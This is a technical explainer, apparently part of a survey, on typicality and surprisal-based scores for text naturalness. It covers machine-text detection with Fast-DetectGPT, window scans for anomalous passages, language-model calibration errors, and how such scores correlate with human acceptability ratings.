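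Their third argument is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a typical set for the coin that lands heads 75% of the time leaves out the all-heads sequence. If we replace one sequence that has 75% heads with the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size but has a higher total probability, because the all-heads sequence is more probable than the one it replaced. If we want a small set with nearly all the probability, we have no reason to prefer the original.

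*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalized version of the typical-set test works well on problems where likelihood had failed, and argues that those failures are therefore not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. Zhang and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion a year later, explain the test's success differently. If a model wrongly gives some unfamiliar images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be far from the training average, so a two-sided test will catch the images whatever the cause. The test would work under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

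For language models, how much the dispute matters depends on what the score is for. Errors in the model matter a lot if the score is used to judge whether a text resembles human writing, but not if it is used to judge whether the text is a plausible draw from that model, since the model then defines what is natural.

Excluding the most probable sequences seems less arbitrary once we specify what else could have produced them, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Suppose a working coin lands heads 75% of the time, but one coin in a trillion is stuck and always lands heads. A run of 1,000 heads has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁵ with a working coin and 1 with a stuck one, so a coin that produces such a run is almost certainly stuck. A particular sequence with 750 heads is even less probable with a working coin, but no common fault would produce it. Language models do have a common fault that makes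 their text too predictable, which is a good reason to exclude the most probable sequences.

Any test that reduces an input to one number also misses changes that leave that number the same. Zhang and colleagues take points from a two-dimensional bell curve and move each one onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The round cloud becomes a line, but every point has the same likelihood as before, so a test based on the likelihood, or on how far it is from the average likelihood, can't detect the change.

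### The text's own expected value

The standardized score avoids the problem of stories and contracts by taking its expected value from the text itself. The developer runs the model once over the text and, at each step, uses the full next-token distribution to calculate the surprisal of the token that occurred, the entropy, and the variance of the surprisal:

vₜ = Σ p(y) × (log₂ p(y))² − hₜ²

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The score for the whole text is

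z = ((s₁ + … + sₙ) − (h₁ + … + hₙ)) / √(v₁ + … + vₙ)

Text with a negative z is over-typical, and text with a positive z is under-typical. In the three-word language where "red" has a probability of 0.8, the surprisal of a word has a standard deviation of 1.2 bits. Five reds in a row have a z of −1.1, which is unremarkable, but 50 in a row have a z of −3.5. The text "green blue green blue green" has a z of 4.5 with only five words.

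Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for length, because the allowed difference per token shrinks as the text grows. It also accounts for how much surprisal varies at each step. A difference of 0.1 bits per token might be negligible in a story, where surprisals vary widely, but large in a text where every step is a choice between a few equally likely options.

The probability of a z of −3 or lower is less certain. If the scores of sampled texts follow a bell curve, about one in 740 will be that low. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest that something like this may hold for long texts, but leave it to future work. Their Chebyshev bound is much looser, allowing up to one in nine texts to score either −3 or lower or +3 or higher. A developer who needs a reliable false-alarm rate should therefore score many of the system's own outputs and set the cut-off from the results.

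### The same score as a detector

In 2023 researchers arrived at the same quantity while trying to recognize machine-written text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, started from the hypothesis that models favour probable tokens more than people do. They score a text x by

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood when a program replaces every token with a fresh draw. The program leaves the context at each step as it was in the original text, so the draws are independent of each other. It doesn't actually have to draw anything, because with fixed contexts it can calculate both values exactly. The mean μ is minus the sum of the entropies, and σ² is the sum of the variances vₜ. Substituting these gives

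d = (−(s₁ + … + sₙ) + (h₁ + … + hₙ)) / √(v₁ + … + vₙ) = −z

The detector's statistic is thus the standardized typicality score with the sign reversed. Bits and natural logarithms give the same result, because the unit cancels. The match is exact when the same model draws the samples and scores them. If a different model draws the samples, a cross-entropy replaces the entropy.

Bao and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They scored each text from five open models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using the model that wrote it. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose full distributions they couldn't see, they used smaller open models. DetectGPT, the earlier method in the table, compares a text with about a hundred slightly rewritten versions.

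| Score | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| Average entropy | 0.505 | 0.266 | 0.379 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

For the open models, entropy alone was no better than guessing, but adding it to the log-likelihood gave the best detector. This corrects for how predictable each position is, so the score measures only whether the chosen token was more or less probable than expected. In one test on ChatGPT's news articles, it reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63. The benefit was largest where likelihood failed completely. On Wikipedia passages continued by Llama 2 13B, log-likelihood scored 0.50 and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.88. Subtracting the expected value improved detection much more than dividing by σ did.

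Machine-written texts typically had a d of about 3, while human texts were close to 0. Text sampled exactly from the distributions that score it should average about 0, so the human texts were typical and the machine texts were more probable than a typical sample. That would happen if the generating software truncated the distribution or lowered the temperature while the detector scored with the unmodified distribution. Consistent with this, detection became easier as Bao and colleagues lowered the temperature or truncated more heavily, and accuracy was 0.9996 at a temperature of 0.6.

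Mudireddy and colleagues found the magazine article several standard deviations too surprising, while the human texts in Bao and colleagues' study scored close to zero. The article's high score may be partly due to Mudireddy and colleagues using only the 100 most probable tokens in each distribution, whereas Bao and colleagues used full distributions. The two studies also used different texts and models.

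The method detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories while misclassifying 1% of human ones. It was more accurate on longer texts, as a standardized score should be. Simple edits reduced its accuracy, which fell from 0.96 to 0.87 when another model paraphrased ChatGPT's sentences one by one. Swapping two neighbouring words in each long sentence had a slightly larger effect.

These figures are dated, because all the models are from 2023 or earlier. *Glimpse* (2024) adapted the method to proprietary models by estimating the parts of their distributions that the developers don't reveal. Machine-written text doesn't always have a high d. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll found in 2026 that text from one model is often too surprising under another. This makes d negative, so a detector that looks only for high values would classify such text as human.

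### Rank among samples

A developer can avoid assuming a bell curve by generating texts for comparison. The developer draws K answers to the same prompt with the system's normal settings and calculates each answer's average surprisal over n tokens. The rank r is the share of these answers whose average is no higher than that of the text under test. If the text is just another sample from the system, it is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, apart from ties. An r close to 0 means the text is over-typical, and an r close to 1 means it is under-typical.

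With 999 samples, an ordinary output has one chance in 1,000 of having the lowest average. The method can't provide stronger evidence than that, however extreme the text is. It also takes a lot of computation, since 999 samples of 500 tokens require generating about half a million tokens for a single prompt. The bootstrap threshold of Nalisnick and colleagues works on the same principle but ranks a batch against real images, and it does most of its calculations before any new input arrives.

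Few samples will end at exactly n tokens, so the easiest way to keep the length equal is to cut longer ones down. But an answer that finishes after 200 tokens may differ in kind from the first 200 tokens of a longer one. Comparing the answer with samples that ended after 180 to 220 tokens is fairer, though it requires generating more samples.

Using the same prompt also makes the expected value more specific. If the prompt asks for a contract, the samples will be contracts, so they have the right average for that kind of text without anyone classifying it. The samples also reproduce the usual decline in surprisal over the course of an answer.

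### Local typicality

An average near the expected value can conceal large errors that cancel out. Suppose a text contains ten garbled tokens, each 12 bits more surprising than expected, and 400 dull ones, each 0.3 bits less surprising than expected. The total deviation is zero. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, define a stricter condition. A text of n tokens is locally typical for a margin ε if

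|sₜ − hₜ| < ε for every t from 1 to n

To check this, the developer calculates sₜ and hₜ as for the standardized score and finds the largest difference between them. Any text that passes also has an average surprisal within ε of its average realized entropy, because an average of differences smaller than ε is also smaller than ε. But a text can meet that average condition and still fail this check, as the garbled text does.

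Meister and colleagues wanted a new definition because language models aren't ergodic and their typical output is often incoherent. They drew on psycholinguistic studies suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information. They also argue that a sentence with a grammatical error in its first half doesn't become acceptable because its second half is unusually predictable.

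However, the condition can be a poor description of what a model produces. For the coin that lands heads 75% of the time, heads is 0.40 bits below the entropy and tails is 1.19 bits above it. A margin below 0.39 bits makes no sequence locally typical, a margin between 0.4 and 1.18 admits only the all-heads sequence, and a margin of 1.2 admits every sequence. No margin selects only the sequences with about 75% heads that the coin tends to produce.

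Long texts are also less likely to keep every token within the margin. If each token independently had a 90% chance of falling within it, the chance that all 500 tokens of a page would do so is about 10⁻²³. Meister and colleagues found that in human text from three language generation tasks, the distribution of sₜ − hₜ has a clear peak and is centred near zero. This supports the claim that human words are close to the expected surprisal on average, but it doesn't show that every word is. A practical score would probably have to allow some exceptions, for example by counting the tokens outside the margin.

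The condition is easier to apply when choosing tokens than when judging finished text. Locally typical sampling calculates the entropy at each step, sorts the tokens by the distance between their surprisal and that entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level τ. It then draws from this list. After "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the candidates come in this order:

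| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Distance from entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.57 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.99 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 | 1.89 |

With τ at 0.2, locally typical sampling keeps only "the" and drops "all", the most probable token. Nucleus sampling at the same level would keep only "all". With τ at 0.7, both methods keep "the" and "all". Meister and colleagues contrast their method with Mirostat, which steers the text towards a fixed surprisal chosen in advance, whereas the target in their method changes with the entropy. In their tests, human readers rated stories generated with locally typical sampling about as highly as those from other sampling methods.

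### A loop that separates the versions

Suppose a model repeats a phrase with the same probabilities as in the example of a memorized text: 0.99 for the next token of the loop and 0.01 for a single alternative, which would end it. Each looping token then has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits, against an entropy of 0.081 bits. If the loop continues without a break, the scores are as follows:

| Length (tokens) | Distance from a fixed 3 bits | Distance from own entropy (bits) | Standardized score | Chance of looping this long |
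|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.066 | −0.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.066 | −1.0 | 37% |
| 400 | 2.99 | 0.066 | −2.0 | 1.8% |
| 900 | 2.99 | 0.066 | −3.0 | 0.012% |

A fixed reference of 3 bits rejects the loop at once. A margin of 0.1 bits around the loop's own entropy accepts it at any length, because the distance is always 0.066 bits. The standardized score takes about 900 tokens to reach −3. For a loop with an exit probability of q at each step, the formula simplifies to

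z = −√(n × q / (1 − q))

so more confident loops take longer to detect. If q is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the score reaches −3 only after about 9,000 tokens.

Every token of the loop also satisfies local typicality with a margin of 0.1 bits. The token that would end the loop has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, far above the entropy, so it would violate the condition.

The rank depends on how the model usually answers the prompt. If its other answers average about 3 bits per token, the loop will come last among them. But if the model loops in 30% of its answers, as one small reasoning model did in the tests by Pipis and colleagues, the loop will rank somewhere in the lowest 30%, and no sensible cut-off would flag it.

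Real loops are even harder to detect with the standardized score, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Suppose the probability of leaving the loop at each token starts at 1% and halves every 50 tokens. The score then levels off at about −0.8, however long the loop runs. About half the time, a model that entered such a loop would never leave it, so the loop really is typical of the model. Detecting the problem requires a reference value from outside the model, such as the average surprisal of human text.

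## Which unnatural sequences does each score miss?

A loop can pass a typicality score because the model assigns high probability to the loop continuing. Texts that are improbable under the model can pass too, because each score reduces a whole text to one number, which very different texts can share.

### A garbled passage and a slight shift

Suppose that tokens in ordinary text are independent and that each token's surprisal has a mean of 3 bits and a standard deviation of 3 bits. One text is ordinary except for a garbled passage of 20 tokens with 12 bits each. In another, every token has 0.1 bits more surprisal than it would in ordinary text, perhaps because a slightly different model wrote it.

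| Length (tokens) | Garbled: total excess (bits) | Garbled: average (bits) | Garbled: standardized score | Shifted: total excess (bits) | Shifted: average (bits) | Shifted: standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 3.18 | 1.9 | 100 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 180 | 3.018 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The total surprisal of n ordinary tokens has a standard deviation of 3√n bits, so a text with an excess of E bits has a standardized score of

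z = E / (3√n)

For the garbled passage, E is 20 × 9 = 180 bits at any length, so z = 60/√n, which falls as the text gets longer. For the shift, E is 0.1 × n, so z = √n/30, which rises with length. With a cut-off of 3, the standardized score catches the garbled passage only in texts of up to 400 tokens and the shift only in texts of at least 8,100, so it misses both between those lengths.

The other scores do no better:

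- **Total log-likelihood** can't separate the garbled passage from 60 extra tokens of ordinary text, which also add 180 bits.
- **Average surprisal** with a fixed cut-off of 3.5 bits catches the passage in texts shorter than 360 tokens and never catches the shift.
- **Rank** follows the standardized score. At 10,000 tokens, the garbled text has a higher average than about 73% of ordinary samples, which is unremarkable.
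- **Local typicality** looks at one token at a time, and a single token of 12 bits isn't rare. If surprisals follow an exponential distribution, which has equal mean and standard deviation, about one ordinary token in 55 has at least that much. A margin wide enough to accept ordinary text will accept every token of the garbled passage.

With a fixed reference value, the shift is even harder to detect in real texts, because subject and style also change a text's average. These differences don't shrink as texts get longer, and the difference between a story and a contract is much larger than a shift of 0.1 bits.

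### Scanning the text in windows

The developer can easily find the garbled passage by scoring short stretches of the text separately. In a window that covers exactly its 20 tokens, the excess is still 180 bits but the standard deviation is only 3√20, or 13.4 bits, so the standardized score is 13.4 whether the whole text has 200 tokens or 10,000.

The developer doesn't know where the passage is, so the window must slide along the text one token at a time. A text of 10,000 tokens has 9,981 windows of 20 tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one window in 740 exceeds 3 by chance, so an ordinary text would have about 13 such windows. To keep the chance of a false alarm for the whole text below 1%, the developer can divide 1% by the number of windows (a Bonferroni correction). That allows each window a false-alarm rate of about one in a million and raises the cut-off to 4.75. At that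 cut-off, the scan can still find 20 tokens that average 6.2 bits instead of 3.

The correction is stricter than necessary because overlapping windows share most of their tokens. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, explain that in a text of n tokens, the highest score among all windows of width w behaves roughly like the highest among n/w separate windows, which is near √(2 ln(n/w)). For 20-token windows in a text of 10,000 tokens, this is about 3.5.

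The window's width also affects the score. A 5-token window inside the garbled passage scores 6.7, a 100-token window around it 6.0, and a 500-token window only 2.7. A developer who doesn't know how long an anomaly will be can scan with windows of every width. Assuming a bell curve, Walther and Perry give the cut-offs for this scan as 4.14 for 1,000 observations, 4.71 for 10,000 and 5.21 for 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in length raises the cut-off by only about 1.

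A single cut-off for all widths is higher than long windows need. There are many more separate short windows than long ones, so the highest score among the short windows is higher by chance, and this sets the cut-off. Walther and Perry lower the cut-off for longer windows, which slightly reduces sensitivity to the shortest. Their methods also lose some sensitivity to windows nearly as long as the whole sequence, which they consider of little practical interest. That sensitivity matters for a naturalness score, because it helps detect a slight shift throughout a text. The developer should therefore keep the score for the whole text alongside the scan.

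Surprisals don't follow a bell curve, since they can't go below zero but can go very high. If they are exponentially distributed, a 20-token window scores above 4.75 about 90 times as often as it would under a bell curve. The cut-off for one false alarm in a million windows is then about 6.4, and the garbled passage still scores far above that. Walther and Perry's version of the Bonferroni method works for any known distribution. A simpler option is to scan many ordinary texts of the same length, record the highest window score in each, and set the cut-off at the value that 99% of those scores stay below.

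Scans also find stretches with too little surprisal. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains a loop of 200 tokens at 0.1 bits each. Measured against a fixed 3 bits per token, the whole text has a standardized score of only −1.9, but a window around the loop scores −13.7.

### Faults that cancel

A text can contain both the garbled passage and a shorter loop. The garbled tokens add 180 bits, and a loop of 62 tokens at 0.1 bits each removes 179.8. If the rest of the text is ordinary, the average is 3 bits to three decimal places, so the text gets an almost perfect score despite two obvious faults. A window scan finds both faults because few windows contain both in full.

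Taking the expected value from the text's own entropy prevents this cancellation. Expected surprisal is low inside the loop, so the loop offsets little of the high surprisal elsewhere. But a long run of slightly dull word choices can still offset it, as in the earlier example of ten garbled tokens and 400 dull ones. Such runs can occur by accident when software favours probable words, and an optimizer could add them to improve the score.

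### The right surprisal in the wrong order

If the coin that lands heads three times out of four gives 750 heads followed by 250 tails, the total surprisal is 750 × 0.415 + 250 × 2, or 811 bits, exactly the expected value for 1,000 tosses. The sequence is therefore in the typical set for any margin, and its standardized score is zero.

The tosses don't look independent. A random ordering of 750 heads and 250 tails switches between heads and tails about 375 times, with a standard deviation of about 12, but this sequence switches only once. The surprisal of each toss doesn't depend on its position, so all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁴² possible orderings have the same probability. No score that uses only the probability of the whole sequence can tell them apart.

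A window scan catches this case because the last 250 tosses are all tails and their surprisal is far too high. It misses a sequence that repeats three heads and a tail 250 times, because every window of 20 tosses has exactly 15 heads and therefore exactly the expected surprisal.

Information theorists have a stricter definition called strong typicality, under which every symbol has to appear about as often as its probability implies. If N(a) is the number of times that symbol a occurs in a sequence of length n, the condition is

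|N(a)/n − p(a)| ≤ ε for every symbol a

Correct word frequencies guarantee an average surprisal close to the entropy, but the reverse isn't true. In the three-word language where "red" has probability 0.8 and the other words 0.1 each, a text of 80 reds, 20 greens and no blues has exactly the expected surprisal. It fails the stricter test because "blue" is missing. About one in 38,000 texts of this length would lack "blue" by chance.

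For the coin, counting heads and tails doesn't help, because both of the suspicious sequences have the right number of each. The developer has to count pairs of neighbouring tosses instead:

| Sequence | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 56.3% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| 750 heads, then 250 tails | 75.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 24.9% |
| Three heads and a tail, repeated | 50.1% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0% |

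Both sequences clearly fail this test. But counting every pair is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs and a page of 500 tokens contains only 499. The expected frequencies also change with the context.

A more practical answer is to choose a few other statistics, such as the number of different words, the share of repeated phrases or the average sentence length. For each, the developer ranks the new text among samples from the same prompt. Ten such tests that each flag 1% of ordinary texts can together flag up to 10%, so the cut-offs have to be stricter, as they do for windows. The developer also has to choose the statistics before looking at the text, because any text is extreme in some respect.

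Surprisal-based scores miss fewer unnatural orderings with a language model than with coin flips, because the model's probabilities depend on what came before. Sorting the words of a page alphabetically changes their surprisals a lot. But the scores still miss any pattern that the model doesn't use in its predictions. For example, the first letters of 20 consecutive sentences could spell out a message. Each opening word and the total surprisal may be ordinary, even though 20 letters picked at random would match a given message only once in about 2 × 10²⁸ attempts.

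### When the model's probabilities are wrong

If the score is meant to show whether a text resembles human writing, errors in the model's probabilities become errors in the score.

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and declared its output to be the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it, and scored 500,000 further sentences with both the new models and the original. The error for a sentence x is

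log p_model(x) − log p_true(x)

so a negative value means that the new model underestimates the sentence.

The new models underestimated the probability of most sentences, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. One model's error fell to almost zero on training sentences after about five passes through the data, but not on new sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error without removing it, and the improvement eventually levelled off. The error also grew faster than sentence length, so a constant error per token doesn't fully explain it.

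To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 successive random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. They were also too high for strings of random tokens.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because any imperfect model gives real samples too much surprisal on average and, since probabilities add up to 1, must give some other sequences too little. The experiment adds that rare but genuine sentences look stranger to the model than they should and damaged ones look less strange, which shrinks the gap that a naturalness score relies on. It doesn't show that damaged sentences score as more natural than real ones. LeBrun and colleagues also warn that their artificial language is probably less structured than a human one.

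Studies from the following year partly support them. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) also measured errors on perturbed text and found that a model trained in the standard way overestimated longer texts more. A different training objective, which weights each position's contribution, kept the error nearly constant. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, used a grammar with 2.5 million rules, derived from a collection of books, as the true source. The log-probabilities of a GPT-2-type model correlated significantly with the grammar's. This is compatible with LeBrun's result, since a model can rank sentences well and still underestimate most of them.

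Nobody appears to have repeated LeBrun and colleagues' experiment with a recent large model. The closest evidence is in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, which compares a model's entropy while it generates text with its surprisal on human text at the same position. In base models, the entropy rose above the surprisal of human text, and the gap widened over passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The proposed explanation is that the model sometimes produces a token it has hardly seen in training, which disrupts the rest of the text. A human text compared with long samples from such a model will look over-typical, even if nothing is wrong with it.

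Increasing model size barely reduced the gap. For ordinary text, the study estimates that a tenfold reduction would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data, though improvement was faster for code. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it became too low, so the same human text would look under-typical under those models.

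The more recent *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports less uniform results. It also used artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. It measured how often two independent draws from the same context coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Some models concentrated their probability too much and others spread it too thinly, depending on the model and the data. More data brought both kinds closer to the truth.

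This is consistent with the underestimation of rare sentences, because squaring makes small probabilities almost disappear and the measure mainly reflects common outcomes. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the error in this measure is at most √K, where K is the model's excess surprisal on text from the true source, measured with natural logarithms. This limit can be useful for single tokens but too loose for whole texts. For a single token with an excess of 0.01, the error is at most 0.1. For a 500-token text with an excess of 0.1 bits per token, K is about 35 and the limit is about 6, which is too high to be informative because the measure can't exceed 1.

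### Natural text can still be wrong

Even a perfect model of human writing would score fluent false statements as natural, because people write them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that the usual training objective doesn't refer to truth, so a high probability indicates only agreement with the training text. A typicality score has the same limit, since an invented reference in the usual format can have exactly the expected surprisal, while a correct but unexpected result may score as unnatural.

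To get closer to correctness, some training methods reward each reasoning trace (the working a model writes before answering) with the probability of the reference answer given the question and the trace. In October 2026, Kao and colleagues reported that this signal gets weaker as traces get longer.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, wrote eight responses of up to 1,536 tokens each to 128 questions from MMLU-Pro and 128 from GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions. After short traces, the reference answer's probability differed clearly between traces that ended in a correct answer and those that ended in a wrong one. After long traces, this difference was smaller, and the eight responses to a question also varied less.

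The measurement concerns the probability of the answer, and not that of the trace. The two are related by

log p(answer | question, trace) = log p(trace, answer | question) − log p(trace | question)

The reference answer can therefore have very different probabilities after two traces with identical surprisal. Kao and colleagues didn't test whether a trace's own average surprisal or typicality separates right answers from wrong ones.

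Kao and colleagues link their result to the asymptotic equipartition property, but the property adds little support because it concerns the average surprisal of a long text, which the few answer tokens at the end hardly affect. To reach their conclusion, they assume that certain trace-specific deviations become nearly equal in long traces. For traces of the same length, the difference between these deviations exactly equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the answer, so the assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. They acknowledge that it is an open question when the assumption holds.

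The evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiment, which has a weakness in that harder questions may produce longer traces. In a separate analysis during training, Kao and colleagues found that the model was less certain before reasoning on questions with long traces and nearly equal rewards. Part of the effect could therefore come from the questions rather than the length. Comparing short and long traces for the same question would help separate the two.

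## Do the scores agree with what people find natural?

To test whether the scores match what readers find natural, researchers compare them with people's ratings of the texts. For single sentences the agreement is moderate, and it improves when the score corrects for word frequency as well as length. For longer generated texts, there is good evidence that people dislike some texts with very low surprisal, but little other evidence on whether the scores and ratings agree.

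### Rating single sentences

Linguists call a sentence acceptable if it seems well-formed and natural to native speakers. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that acceptability can't simply mean high probability. Sentence probabilities add up to 1, so only a finite number of sentences can reach any fixed cut-off above zero (at most 100 can have a probability of 0.01 or more), but a language has no limit on its acceptable sentences. Rare words are another problem, since "I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable.

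To correct for both length and rare words, they used a score called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), which other researchers had proposed for a different task:

SLOR = (log₂ p(y) − log₂ p_u(y)) / n

Here p_u(y) is the product of the overall frequencies of the words in the sentence, so it ignores their order and context. Suppose "cat" has 8 bits of surprisal after "I saw a" and "yak" has 14, but based on overall frequency alone they would have 14 and 20. The context lowers each word's surprisal by 6 bits, so the two sentences have the same SLOR. SLOR is therefore a per-word likelihood ratio between the language model and a model that uses only word frequencies.

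To get sentences of varying quality, Lau and colleagues machine-translated text into another language and back, which introduced many kinds of errors. They used 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus, 2,500 from English Wikipedia and 500 each from the German, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias. They also used 133 example sentences that linguists wrote, leaving out any with an odd meaning. Online raters judged the sentences, and each translated sentence received an average of 12 to 16 ratings. The researchers excluded people who gave low ratings to unaltered sentences or high ratings to nearly everything.

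They trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words each. A small recurrent neural network, a design that newer architectures have replaced, did best on the translated sentences. The table gives the correlation between its scores and the average human ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

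| Sentences | Total log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood | SLOR | Best word-level score | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
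| Linguists' examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

SLOR comes fairly close to an individual rater on the translated sentences, but its correlation of 0.57 with the ratings means it accounts for only about a third of their variance.

Dividing by length alone helped much less than SLOR, which also subtracts word frequency, and it lowered the correlation for some of the other models. Subtracting word frequency without dividing by length also worked badly, with a correlation of only 0.31 on the British National Corpus. The resulting score is a total likelihood ratio, so it favours long sentences.

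The word-level scores divide each word's surprisal by the surprisal its frequency alone would give it, and then use only the worst words or an average over words. On English Wikipedia, the score of the third-worst word in a sentence predicted the ratings better than SLOR did. The table shows the best of eight such scores for each collection, which slightly overstates how well they perform. Still, their success suggests that people often react to a few bad words rather than to the sentence's average.

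The linguists' examples show this most clearly. Each has fewer than ten words, and often one word reveals the error. Lau and colleagues tested a simple model that predicted each word from only the one before it. Its correlation was 0.51 when they scored each sentence by its worst word and 0.26 when they used the average log-likelihood. The recurrent network did poorly on these sentences with every score.

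A reply to this work, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), argues that a much simpler method is enough. The method combines the frequencies of four- or five-word sequences, the frequencies of single words and a penalty for misspellings. Its scores correlated with the average ratings more strongly than the raters' reliability. A high correlation may therefore mean only that misspellings and strange word sequences affect both the scores and the ratings, and it doesn't show that a score would reflect subtler problems. The paper also suggests that dividing by length may be right for some languages and wrong for others.

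Like average surprisal, SLOR can rank a repetitive loop above ordinary text. Neither collection of sentences was designed to include loops, so these correlations don't test that weakness.

### Fitting the corrections instead of fixing them

SLOR corrects every model by the same amount. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, asked how much correction each model needs. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

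MORCELA = (log p(y) − β × log p_u(y) + γ) / n

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. A smaller β weakens the correction for word frequency. A positive γ adds γ/n to each sentence's score, which raises the scores of shorter sentences more. The researchers fitted β and γ to human ratings by linear regression.

The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Each pair of sentences had equally plausible meanings, but only one sentence was acceptable. Native English speakers in the United States had rated the sentences from 1 to 7, and the ratings were rescaled to make generous and strict raters comparable. Tjuatja and colleagues tested two families of open models, Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (125 million to 30 billion). To compare the scores fairly, they fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences, measured the correlation on the rest, and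 repeated this for each fifth.

MORCELA beat SLOR for every model. For the largest Pythia models, it raised the correlation by as much as 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over the total log-likelihood. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so even the best score was well short of human agreement. (This ceiling is higher than the one in the study by Lau and colleagues because it compares two averages, which are more stable than one person's ratings.)

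These are the best values for some of the Pythia models, fitted on all the sentences:

| Parameters | Frequency weight β | Length term γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| 160 million | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |

Larger models needed less correction for word frequency, though they still needed a lot. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to larger models using context better. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but may be quite predictable in a scientific article, and a model that predicts it well there needs less correction for its rarity. On about 100 million tokens of other text, the models that predicted rare tokens better generally had a lower β, which supports this explanation.

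The length term, γ, was positive for every model, so dividing by length overcorrected and made long sentences look too natural. The overcorrection was greater for larger models. Fitting γ alone produced most of the improvement over SLOR, while fitting only the other adjustment, β, produced little or none.

One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a model has little context to use at the start of a sentence. Suppose context doesn't change the log-probability of the first two tokens but raises that of each later token by 5 units. A five-token sentence then has a SLOR of 15/5 = 3, while a 20-token sentence has 90/20 = 4.5, though the sentences are equally ordinary. Adding γ = 10 to the numerators gives both a score of 5. A model that gained 6 units per later token would need γ = 12, which fits the rise in γ with model size.

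The longest sentence in the data had 34 tokens. With γ at 11.6, the bonus is 2.3 per token for a five-token sentence but only 0.02 per token for a 500-token page, so this correction hardly matters for long texts. Long texts may need other corrections, such as one for the gradual fall in surprisal over a text, which can't be seen in short sentences.

### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

The sentence studies test for a linear relationship, in which a more probable sentence is always better after the corrections. Generated texts cover a wider range of probabilities, including the very high ones that a search can find.

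*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) directly compared likelihood with human ratings. The researchers selected generated responses with a wide range of likelihoods, and crowdworkers rated how good each one was in its context, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with likelihood up to a total log-likelihood of −58.09 and then fell, a decline the paper calls the likelihood trap. The turning point applies only to the model and text length used in the study.

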